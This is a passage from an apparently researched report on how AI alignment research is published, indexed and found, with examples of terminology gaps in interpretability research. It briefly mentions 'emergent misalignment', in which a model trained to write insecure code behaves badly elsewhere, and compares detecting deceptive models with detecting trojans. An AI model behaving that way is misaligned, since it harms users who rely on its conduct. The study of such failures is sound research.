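A clear answer of "unstudied" is only as reliable as the index, however. All 40 questions were new, so a program that always answered "unstudied" would have scored 100%. Zyskind also tested 40 other questions that a published paper had answered. GPT-6-Astra recognised all of them as answered when that paper was on the list it received. When the paper was not on the list, it recognised 24 of the 26 questions whose answering paper it could name from memory, but only 3 of the other 14.

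Suppose that 20% of a researcher's questions already have a published answer. If the tool can reach those answers, a question it labels "unstudied" is very unlikely to have one. If the tool can't reach them and the model doesn't remember them, it will label about 79% of the answered questions and 98% of the open ones "unstudied". The chance that an answer exists is then (0.2 × 0.79) ÷ (0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.98), or about 17%, which is so close to the original 20% that she has learned almost nothing by asking. The 79% comes from only 14 questions, but the conclusion would be similar if it were 60%.

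Paywalls add to the problem, since 37% of the real papers that agents cited in the heart-protein test were closed to the public. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ask in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* what can count as new when agents can't read part of the literature. A careful report would list the sources the agent searched and the papers it couldn't open.

### Whether small fields gain more or less

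None of these studies compares small fields with large ones. The heart-protein test comes closest to a search of a small literature, and even the best of its seven agents missed about half of the articles. But those articles were all more than twenty years old, so agents might do better in a young field whose work is all online.

Language models probably recall papers from large fields better than papers from small ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references generated by ten models. Those that matched real papers had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, while the medians for the papers' fields were between 50 and 100. A field of a hundred people may have no paper with 359 citations, so its members can't rely on a model to recall papers that a search index lacks.

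A small field has more to gain from tools that can find papers written in another field's vocabulary, since most of the work relevant to it lies outside it. That work is often well indexed, and the main obstacle to finding it is that nobody in the small field knows what to call it. The tools are likely to help less with work inside the field, where asking a colleague may be just as good.

The field can make its own index, a public page with the title, abstract and alternative terms for each of 1,000 works, including posts and reports. This would come to a few hundred thousand words. A language model can read the whole index in batches for each question, so papers would no longer be missed because they matched the keywords poorly or ranked low in the search results.

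Before building anything, a field could check why searches miss its papers. Its members could pick 30 works they consider important, half of them published outside journals, and look up each title in Google Scholar and OpenAlex. They could then describe each work to an AI tool without using the work's own terms and see whether the tool finds it. If the title searches miss most of the posts and reports, the field needs an index. If the title searches find them but the AI tool doesn't, adding alternative terms to the abstracts would help more.

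## The channels through which alignment work circulates

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when the systems don't. Their work ranges from mathematical theories of agency to experiments on the newest language models. "AI safety" is a broader term that can also cover misuse and policy, but people often use the two terms interchangeably.

Much of this work never appears in a journal. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They also collected 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, and 494 transcripts of talks and interviews.

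These counts make the Forum look three times as important as arXiv partly because of how the team collected the papers. They had extended an older list by hand, and it showed a sharp fall in new papers after 2019, which they suspected was a gap in their collection. So they trained a program to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, ran it on arXiv's main AI category, and added the 4,621 papers it picked out. With these included, papers outnumber posts by more than two to one. But given one alignment paper and one of the other papers, the program would score the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, so many of the 4,621 were probably not about alignment.

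Theoretical work tended to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv, so anyone who read only one of them got a lopsided picture of the field.

| Channel | Who selects | Who sees it | Can people find and cite it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Moderators, with light checks | Anyone who searches or browses | Yes |
| Conferences | Reviewers | Attendees and readers of proceedings | Yes, except for many workshop papers |
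| Company research pages | The company | People who follow the company | As web pages, unless there is also a preprint |
| Alignment Forum | Members and administrators | Researchers, and LessWrong's readers | Easily on the site, less reliably elsewhere |
| LessWrong | Voters, after light moderation | A wider public | As for the Forum |
| Newsletters | Usually one editor | Subscribers | They mostly point to other work |
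| Yearly reviews | A small team | Newcomers and researchers | Yes, as a web page and spreadsheet |
| X | Authors and the site's ranking | Mostly followers | Hardly |
| Shared drafts | The author | Whoever receives the link | No |
| Training programmes | Mentors and staff | Readers of the resulting papers | Usually, through the papers |

### Papers and company pages

arXiv has no category for alignment. Most alignment papers sit in its general AI category, as Kirchner and colleagues found, so a reader can't browse a short daily list as a high-energy physicist can. The Guardrail, a weekly digest that began in January 2026, screened between 664 and 1,352 papers a week to choose its ten.

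People who want alignment papers therefore have to filter by keyword or author. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey by the consultancy Arb Research, searched arXiv titles and abstracts for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability". Its *Methodology* page explains that some academics use "steerability" instead of "alignment". The review also collected every paper by about 120 safety researchers, which would catch papers that used none of the three terms.

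The big machine learning conferences accept alignment papers, and a paper there counts towards an academic career. The founders of the Alignment Journal, which opened in 2026, argue that these conferences favour short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding, and often have no place for work outside conventional computer science. They were making the case for their own venue, but the lack of a place for such work would explain why so much theory goes to the Forum.

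Alignment also has its own conferences and workshops. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published proceedings from its second conference in 2026. The research organisation FAR.AI has held a series of workshops in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco, and the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) took place in March. People at a workshop can hear about unfinished work, but there is often no formal publication for others to find.

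AI companies publish a good deal of alignment research on their own websites, where they decide what appears. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, for example, is on Anthropic's site and reports work that Chen, Wen and Kirchner did during the company's fellowship programme for researchers. A reader who follows only academic venues could miss such a report unless the authors also post a preprint.

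### How the Alignment Forum works

The AI Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. The new forum opened in a trial version in July 2018 and launched officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum page *AI Alignment Forum*. The team behind LessWrong, a public site for discussing reasoning and AI, built and runs it. In the launch announcement, the team wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or a conference. They chose a forum because they thought it would allow faster and more comprehensive peer review.

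Only members can post directly to the AI Alignment Forum. Its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* puts the membership at 50 to 100, although several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts (roughly two a day) and 9,000 comments by then. To become a member, a person usually needs several existing members to be excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

Everyone else can either post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the post to the Forum, or submit a post to the Forum and get a decision within three days. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, and submissions appear there immediately, whether or not the Forum accepts them. Rejections come with at least one sentence of explanation.

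Readers vote posts up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. LessWrong and the Forum keep separate scores. LessWrong shows both, while the Forum shows only its own. A non-member whose post reaches the Forum can then vote there too. Scores partly determine which posts readers see first, and the arXiv experiments showed that position on a list matters.

Two forum features help with older posts. Tags group posts by topic, and each post lists later posts that link to it. These lists are a citation index for the forum, and they allow forward chaining through a literature that journal indexes don't cover. Arb's team used them to look for criticism of each line of research. However, the lists don't include arXiv papers that cite a post.

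Outside the two sites, posts are harder to track. The page for *AI #197* (Zvi, 2026), a newsletter issue posted on LessWrong on 3 December, has hidden tags that give a citation title and author. Academic search engines such as Google Scholar read tags like these, which makes the page easier to index. But the tag gives the author only as "Zvi", and one of the most prolific theorists in Kirchner and colleagues' data is known only as "Diffractor". Work can be cited under a pseudonym, but a search for everything a person has written may not connect the pseudonym to their papers.

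Some people have complained about the closed membership. In a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator said the team would probably turn down almost any application and preferred to invite people. A comment on the 2021 FAQ defends the strict filter because it gives researchers a site where they can trust that everything is worth seeing, even if it leaves out some good posts. That's a reasonable tradeoff for a reader with little time, but it makes the Forum a poor place to check whether an idea is new, which is a reason to search LessWrong as well.

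### Newsletters and the yearly review

At least three regular newsletters were still appearing in late 2026. *Paper Highlights of October 2026* (Gasteiger, 2026) covers the month's best safety papers, a selection Gasteiger admits is subjective. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* is written for a general audience and mostly covers companies and governments. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter covers all of the week's AI news, and the issue of 3 December is a 78-minute read.

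| Newsletter | Frequency | Mainly covers | Still appearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasteiger | Monthly | Machine learning papers on safety | Yes, 3 November 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | Fortnightly | News and policy | Yes, 24 November 2026 |
| Zvi | Weekly | All AI news, with comment | Yes, 3 December 2026 |
| The Guardrail | Weekly | Ten arXiv papers | Until at least 30 March 2026 |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Irregular | Machine learning research on safety | Unclear |

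None of them lists everything. In the eleven issues that give a count, The Guardrail's editors chose 110 of 9,716 papers, or about 1%, although many of the rest may have had little to do with alignment. Gasteiger's newsletter, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, is probably the most useful for keeping up with experiments. According to an earlier issue, it mainly covers machine learning research on frontier models and draws on arXiv and conferences, so a theorist who publishes on the Forum would have little chance of appearing in it.

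Newsletters also come and go. Kirchner and colleagues took 420 article summaries from one newsletter in 2022. When Arb's team compiled links for 2025, they drew on four people's newsletters and lists, but not that one.

The closest thing to a catalogue of recent work is Arb's review. The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and organises about 800 links into some 70 research agendas, up from about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team attributes the increase to growth in the field and a more thorough search. They started with 3,300 candidate links and used language models to sort them. The models systematically missed things, so the team then went through the filtered list by hand. They spent about two hours on each entry. They also followed X for a year, so work that circulates there can end up in a lasting list if a team member notices it.

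The review had errors of its own. In the comments, someone from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, pointed out that the links to three of its works were correct but the titles appeared to be made up. A critique listed in the same entry didn't seem to exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The company noticed because it read its own entry, a check that wouldn't happen for work by people who don't read LessWrong.

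The next edition would be due about now. A team member said they were considering updating the review continuously instead of once a year.

### A journal and a database

The Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit in 2026, and by late October its website was open to everyone and listed papers under review. The journal has eight senior editors and pays its reviewers. Its published articles will form a permanent record and carry the standard identifiers that academic indexes use, which Forum posts lack.

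Each accepted paper will come with a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer explains its strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it. The organisers tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, where they offered a reviewer $100 for each abstract. They had less conflict with authors than they expected. These abstracts might help readers recognise papers that are relevant to their own problems.

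But the journal will bring together only part of the literature. It publishes theory and other principled analysis, and according to the Alignment Journal's statement of scope, editors will reject benchmark papers, datasets and surveys without deep synthesis. They are also unlikely to review papers on governance. Authors must first post their paper to one of five preprint servers, which don't include the Alignment Forum, so with few exceptions, someone who has published an idea as a Forum post will have to turn it into a preprint before submitting. Philanthropists are funding the journal's first year, and it will then need more donations or another source of money.

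A former quantitative trader who had recently moved into AI safety and couldn't find relevant papers or datasets built the new database. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes how the trader started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read, summarise and tag the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database contains almost 4,000 papers, and a researcher can give the summaries to an AI model and ask which ones are relevant to a problem.

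This is forward chaining on a large scale, and it has the usual weakness that a paper citing only one or two of the original 350 is left out. The author acknowledges that the method under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version. Commenters soon noticed that the results included nothing from Distill, an online journal. To add forum posts, the author turned to an existing collection, the Alignment Research Dataset. Its maintainer replied that the public copy was out of date and took most of the blame for the delay.

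The comments also mention Transformer Circuits, the website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Most of its papers are on arXiv too, but a former member of the team said those copies had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the website. A search tool that ranks papers by citations could put some of the field's best-known work near the bottom.

### Drafts, fellowships and telling people

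Alignment researchers often share drafts as Google Docs before publishing. Arb's team calls these documents "samizdat", after the banned writing that Soviet dissidents passed around, and mostly leaves them out of its review. The team sent its own 80-page draft to ten friends in the field, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. It also contacted people working on most of the agendas for which it had found no public output that year.

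Asking readers publicly what is missing also seems fairly common. Arb invited corrections in the comments. In 2026, a group of social science doctoral students posted a list of 200 AI safety papers on LessWrong and asked what they had overlooked. One reader replied that training programmes keep up-to-date lists of their papers, including about 185 papers from the MATS programme alone, and guessed that adding these lists would bring the total to 400 or 500.

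These programmes pair newcomers with mentors from companies, universities and nonprofits. That gives a newcomer at least one well-connected contact, and Crane's study suggests that one may be enough. People who don't get a place have to find another way in.

All this is a loose norm of asking for comments. There doesn't seem to be a written expectation that researchers contact people with overlapping projects, or a rule about credit like the one in the NIH's exchange groups. The Alignment Journal may partly help, since it plans to announce submissions publicly and let researchers volunteer to review them. People working on a similar problem would then hear about a paper before publication, although they could have found it earlier if it was already a preprint.

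Some alignment researchers keep work private or show it to only a few people because they worry that their results could help companies build more powerful AI faster. This reason for secrecy is less common in mathematics or economics. In a 2022 survey, one researcher said they kept certain notes on paper for security, so they couldn't search them by keyword.

### What alignment researchers say

Nobody appears to have surveyed alignment researchers about how they find papers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) is about their psychology and views.

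The 2022 survey comes closest. It collected 22 responses about how people worked, in order to design AI tools for them. About half of the respondents used the Alignment Forum as their main place to communicate research. When asked about bottlenecks, they mentioned having too much to read, difficulty finding the right papers, and not knowing what others had done or were doing. One wanted help checking whether someone had already had the same idea under a different name. Another skipped most of the Forum and followed a few people they knew.

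The organisers recruited respondents through a post on LessWrong, so forum users were probably over-represented, as arXiv and SPIRES users were in the physicists' survey. The alignment survey had 22 respondents, so it shows only that some researchers had these problems. It also predates the AI search tools that many researchers presumably use now.

### Beside physics, economics and mathematics

| Arrangement | In the older fields | In alignment |
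|---|---|---|
| List of all new papers | arXiv's daily lists for each area of physics; New Economics Papers' alerts by subfield | None |
| Complete index | INSPIRE; MathSciNet | A yearly review and a database, both partial |
| One record for all versions of a work | INSPIRE | None; the post, preprint and company page stay separate |
| Tracking of later citations | INSPIRE, for the whole field | Google Scholar for papers, LessWrong's links for posts |
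| Dedicated journals | Many | One new one |
| Public place to ask questions | MathOverflow | Alignment Forum and LessWrong |
| Early circulation | Preprints and working papers | Preprints, posts and shared drafts |

Alignment research does well on speed and open discussion. A researcher can publish a half-formed idea in the morning and have expert criticism by the evening, a process that took months even in the NIH groups. Later readers can see the criticism alongside the post. The Alignment Journal's founders object that this review is very uneven, because only the most popular work gets deep scrutiny.

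These channels mainly lack completeness. A physicist who finds nothing in INSPIRE, or a mathematician who finds nothing in MathSciNet, has a little evidence that the work doesn't exist. An alignment researcher has no single place where a failed search means much. She would have to search arXiv, the forums and several company websites, and even then could miss work in a Google Doc. INSPIRE has a full-time staff, while a handful of people maintain the alignment lists, some of them in their spare time.

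Alignment papers, like economics papers, circulate as drafts for a long time before publication. The editors of New Economics Papers all choose from a common pool of new papers, but each alignment newsletter starts from its editor's own reading, so it is hard to know what the newsletters have all missed.

### Whether the field is still small or preparadigmatic

The size of the field depends heavily on what one counts.

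| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 people | 2018 | People working on alignment, according to the Forum's launch announcement |
| 1,815 authors | 2015–2025 | Authors of the doctoral students' 200 papers |
| About 800 links | Year to November 2025 | Technical safety work in Arb's review |
| Almost 4,000 papers | 2020–2026 | The database that Claude compiled |
| About 30,000 articles | 2017–2022 | AI safety, broadly defined |

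The last figure comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO estimates that these articles made up 2% of all AI research and that annual output grew by 315% over the period, or about a third each year. The articles had 33 citations on average, compared with 16 for all AI research. But the research clusters ETO highlights include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, which many alignment researchers would put in neighbouring fields. A few very famous papers can also raise an average, so the citation figure doesn't show that a typical alignment paper is easy to find or widely read.

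The doctoral students chose their 200 papers by hand. They started with landmark papers, followed X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, searched for prominent researchers on Google Scholar, and compared the result with four expert reading lists. They then mapped co-authorship and found that over 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by "betweenness", which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but their authors collaborated less with other institutions than academics did.

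If news travels along these ties, much of what passes between companies and universities depends on a few people who have worked in both. The evidence is indirect, because the map shows collaboration, not who reads whom. The students left out citations because they couldn't find a convincing way to compare counts for papers of different ages, and because a citation can be a criticism. The papers average at least nine authors, and a paper with 60 authors connects people who may never have spoken. The students also chose well-known papers, which leaves out the isolated researchers who would be most likely to miss relevant work.

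Alignment as a whole is no longer a small field, but many of its parts are. Arb's team guesses that more than 500 people at AI companies work only on adjusting models' behaviour through training. The review's 800 links cover 70 agendas, an average of about 11 each. It lists 44 works on sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into understandable pieces, and only four on tiling agents, the study of how an AI system could modify itself without becoming misaligned. The tiling agents group is probably small enough for everyone to know each other.

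Arb's team estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year, which would double its size in just under four years. If people miss the most work when a field is growing fast, as suggested earlier, alignment researchers are likely to be missing a lot now.

There is a good case that the field is preparadigmatic. The Forum's FAQ used the word in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues wrote of a lack of unifying paradigms and found no accepted way to divide the field up. More recent evidence points the same way. Between 2024 and 2025, Arb's team changed the review's main division from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box" methods, and an attempt to derive categories automatically didn't work well. People also still disagree about what counts as a contribution, much as Kuhn's early schools did. The Alignment Journal rejects interpretability papers that report what someone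 found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Such papers appear regularly elsewhere in the field.

Parts of the field, though, look a lot like Kuhn's normal science. Gasteiger's pick for paper of the month in February 2025 reported "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated ways. By November, Arb's review listed 17 works on the subject. That one result had given people a set of related puzzles and a method for working on them, which is close to what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. Chen and colleagues could set AI systems to work on ten alignment failures because public benchmarks already existed to measure them. The students' four reading lists also suggest that people agree on at least some of what newcomers should read.

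Kuhn's revised account, in which early schools have paradigms of their own, probably fits alignment research best. Researchers studying emergent misalignment share a name for the problem and an experiment they all know, so they should be able to find most of each other's papers with a keyword search. Researchers asking what an agent is may need to search under several sets of terms, and much of what they want will be in forum posts.

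## Duplicated and uncited work in alignment research

Differences in terminology can also hide work that people outside alignment research have already done. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made this complaint about interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) in a series of blog posts in early 2023. In a podcast interview about the series (Filan, 2023), he called the field largely "pre-paradigmatic" and said that researchers didn't fully understand what they were looking for.

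Casper wrote that most safety-minded interpretability research came from a few groups whose members knew each other and talked on the Alignment Forum. He had often heard people in this community advise newcomers to start a project instead of reading much of the literature. He helped write a survey of interpretability methods in which only 4 of the 21 subsections relied substantially on the community's work. In his view, its members had reinvented, reframed or renamed several things that other researchers had already developed. He chose his examples to support this view, so they don't show how often this happens, but two are specific enough to check.

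### Superposition and entanglement

A neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. *Superposition* is a proposed explanation in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activations across the neurons.

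| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, so neither has a single meaning, but together they show which feature is active. If all three are active at once, the numbers cancel out and both neurons have the same values as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at the same time.

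Researchers had been studying a similar problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used the term. Work on *disentanglement* aims for representations in which each number corresponds to one underlying property, such as an object's colour or position. In 2016, Arora and colleagues called words with several meanings "polysemous" and used "superposition" to describe the lists of numbers that represent them. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons that detect several unrelated features, and in 2020 they called these neurons polysemantic. Casper concluded that much of the safety community's work on the subject was less novel than it seemed.

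Entanglement and superposition overlap but aren't identical. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, and represents colour as (1, 1) and size as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled and the neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because each feature could have had its own neuron. So Casper's parallel with entanglement fits polysemanticity better than superposition. The closest predecessor he gives for superposition is a 1989 paper by Thorpe on representing more concepts than there are dimensions, which used yet another name, "distributed coding".

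Olah and colleagues seem to have known about the entanglement literature they didn't cite. Casper thought so, and their 2020 article mentions it without citing anything. Olah was one of four people Casper thanked for discussions and comments, so he had a chance to object. Casper accepted that most of the older papers studied autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, but he didn't see why that made them irrelevant. Of the three causes of a citation gap, neglect fits best, though if Olah and colleagues thought the older papers addressed a different problem, the gap was partly a failure to recognise their relevance.

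Newer readers could still miss the earlier work, because someone who learned about polysemantic neurons from the 2020 article had no reference to follow and little reason to search for "disentanglement". By 2022, according to Casper, researchers from the same circle were discussing related work much more thoroughly, but many people had already learned the newer terms.

### Contrast-consistent search and probing

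A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. To test whether a language model represents tense, they might collect its activations for sentences labelled "past" or "present" and see whether a probe can learn to predict the label from them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this use of probes in natural language processing (NLP) back to about 2016.

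In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, *p* and *q*, and training tries to minimise

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small if at least one probability is near 0, so it penalizes a probe that always answers 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

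Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a clearer name for the method, and he preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised" because the method depends on pairs of opposite statements. He described these objections to the terminology as nitpicks. Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe, but Casper found that they didn't discuss the literature on probing, where others had already trained probes without labels.

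Burns and colleagues used the word "probe", so they presumably knew about probing, and the problem is again mostly a lack of engagement. They may not have known about the particular unlabelled probes Casper had in mind. He didn't identify an earlier paper that trained a probe to be consistent in this way, so his example shows missing references and a confusing name but not a duplicated method.

Missing references of this kind can harm new research because the older literature contains warnings. NLP researchers had found that, without proper controls, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the newer methods have many of the same problems, including the difficulty of showing that a model uses the information a probe finds. A newcomer who knew only the name "contrast-consistent search" might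 not think to look for these warnings.

### Replies to Casper

Several commenters agreed with Casper, and one had seen the same thing in research on how AI systems can learn human values. That commenter also thought *causal scrubbing* might duplicate work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by replacing the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network still behaves the same way. One of the method's developers replied that they had known Geiger's work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

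A reader with only the reference list would probably have guessed that they didn't know about Geiger. An author has an obvious motive to say otherwise, but the reply is still better evidence of why the reference is missing than its absence alone.

Other commenters thought Casper had overstated some of the parallels. He had written that detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a *trojan*, a hidden behaviour planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. One commenter objected that a trojan makes a model behave very differently when the trigger appears, whereas a deceptive model may behave quite normally, and whether it is deceptive depends partly on the reasoning behind its behaviour. Later in the series, Casper called the two problems very similar but not entirely equivalent.

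A similar dispute concerned *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification. Casper argued that explaining a network is much the same task, since someone has to find a program that describes what the network does. Safety researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing tasks simple enough for a person to write the program by hand. A commenter thought "reinvention" was far too strong a word for this, and pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed that they can, but replied that toy work should eventually produce competitive tools, and that after six years he saw no clear trend in that direction.

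The most basic objection was that rediscovering or reframing an idea can be valuable. People don't see every consequence of what they already know, so a new description can make a useful step obvious, and rediscovering an idea teaches skills that reading about it doesn't. Casper, who comments as scasper, agreed that some reframing is productive but didn't think it reliably was. He thought reframing had created "generational confusion" in the case of superposition.

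Another commenter said that groups often study the same topic under different names, and that this isn't necessarily bad. Casper answered that the terminology had confused and limited him. He added that disentanglement researchers had produced useful methods for building more interpretable networks, while the safety community had not. The commenter replied that groups that share a topic rarely do the same technical work. A convincing case would identify a result that someone claimed as new after someone else had published it.

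The commenter was right that Casper hadn't shown much duplication in the strict sense. None of his evidence on superposition involves two teams running the same experiment. But researchers can lose a lot without repeating anything, if a method that would have helped them is in a literature they don't read. Diaconis, for example, spent 20 years stuck on a problem that Soviet mathematicians knew a good deal about.

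### How the two literatures have come together since

The later history of superposition supports both sides. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents it as a success for a new theoretical perspective. Safety researchers built a toy network that showed superposition, then borrowed ideas from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. This work led to sparse autoencoders, which became a standard tool for finding features in language models.

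Compressed sensing normally assumes that each feature's pattern is known, as in the rows of the table above. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that this is unrealistic for a trained network, so researchers have to learn the patterns too. A sparse autoencoder learns them by turning a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers and reconstructing the activations from that list. It is trained to make accurate reconstructions from lists with few large entries.

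So a toy problem did lead to a widely used method, and the reframing probably helped. But the method came from outside the field, and researchers found it by engaging with an older literature, which is what Casper wanted. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers had been using sparse codes since at least 2018.

Disentanglement research was useful too. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders with measures from that literature and acknowledged that the underlying question wasn't new. They generated sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most of the autoencoders' features responded to only one property, but each property was generally spread over about ten features. Changing a single feature to steer a model often affected unrelated properties as well. Simple probes were much better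 than sparse autoencoders at identifying a property chosen in advance.

Some of the measures they used date from 2018, several years before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models, so safety researchers could have run a similar test earlier. The older scores alone would have been misleading, though, because they didn't predict how well steering worked.

The history by Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose own earlier work was in NLP, helps explain why the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities drifted apart. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his approach from the methods then dominant in computer vision. When he and others turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had already been pursuing similar goals for years. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops.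 Many NLP researchers didn't know the mechanistic community existed, and its members may have taken the NLP researchers' silence for a lack of interest.

NLP papers were in public conference proceedings, so safety researchers could have found them with an ordinary search, while an NLP researcher looking for safety work would have had to know which forum to read. Even so, a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited *activation patching* to a 2022 paper, although others had first applied it to neural networks in 2020. (The technique copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes.) Popular tutorials often started their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily repeat the mistake.

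When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that they were reinventing existing tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also reports the mechanistic researchers' reply that more detailed explanations of mechanisms provided deeper insight. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe saw signs of unity, such as shared speakers at workshops, but mechanistic researchers still submitted little to specialised NLP venues.

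Recent papers suggest that the gap has narrowed further. Casper and Geiger co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper's opening still doesn't name the disentanglement literature, but other papers now connect the two vocabularies or credit older work.

| Paper | Connection to older work |
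|---|---|
| *FaithfulSAE* (2025) | Credits Arora and colleagues for evidence of superposition, and links it to compressed sensing |
| *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) | Compares what "feature" means in mechanistic work with the hidden factors that causal representation learning assumes |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) | Credits probes to NLP and representation learning, and says they can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis |
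| Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* | Puts sparse autoencoders under "representation disentanglement" |

Papers that use both vocabularies are the easiest to find when searching for links between the two literatures, so these examples can't show what share of authors now cite both. Terminology is also still unsettled. *Causality is Key* notes that "feature" can mean a single neuron, a direction in a network's activity or part of a circuit. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms, and that their work is still spread across preprints, conferences and blogs. Its map of the literature combines papers from OpenAlex with blog posts that had to be added by hand.

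### A count of citations between two fields

The best count of missing connections in alignment research compares work on reward models with work on evaluation metrics. A *reward model* scores an AI system's answers so that training can favour the better ones, and it is central to how companies align language models. An *evaluation metric* also scores answers, but to measure how good a system is. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, examined the citations in up to 300 papers a year from each field between 2021 and 2025. Less than 10% of all the citations were to the other field, while nearly 40% of those in reward-model papers were to work on reward models.

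Gehrmann identified a cited paper's field by words such as "reward" or "metric" in its title or abstract, which is a crude method. It's also hard to say how high the share should be, because a paper on reward models could cite every relevant paper on metrics and still be under 10%, since most of its references would be about other things. Robinson and Goodman found that the median medical trial cites 21% of relevant earlier trials, but they knew how many relevant trials there were, so the two figures aren't comparable.

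A small experiment gives a better idea of the effects of this separation. A paper introducing a benchmark for reward models reported that some translations were hard to compare, and suggested that this would need more sophisticated methods. It hadn't tried any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tested one that was three years old and much smaller than the leading models. It scored 86 on translations from English to Chinese, against 80 and 79 for the two best models, and was only one point behind the better of them on English to German. It did much worse on translations into English, so the older work offered a partial solution.

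### Safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers together in AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics mostly studies harms from existing systems, such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 102,000 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

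Their main measure is *homophily*, the share of links that join two people from the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a link between the groups counts against each group's figure but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the groups, the percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics.

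If authors ignored these groups when choosing colleagues, homophily would still be just over 50%. Safety researchers account for about 55% of the ends of all these links, so random pairing would put two safety researchers together about 30% of the time (0.55²) and two ethics researchers together about 20% of the time (0.45²).

Even that baseline is too low, because a joint paper helps determine which group each of its authors belongs to. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, tosses a coin to choose between two subjects for each one, and is grouped by the subject of most of her papers. Two people who share one paper would then be in the same group 62.5% of the time, even if nobody had any preference about whom to work with.

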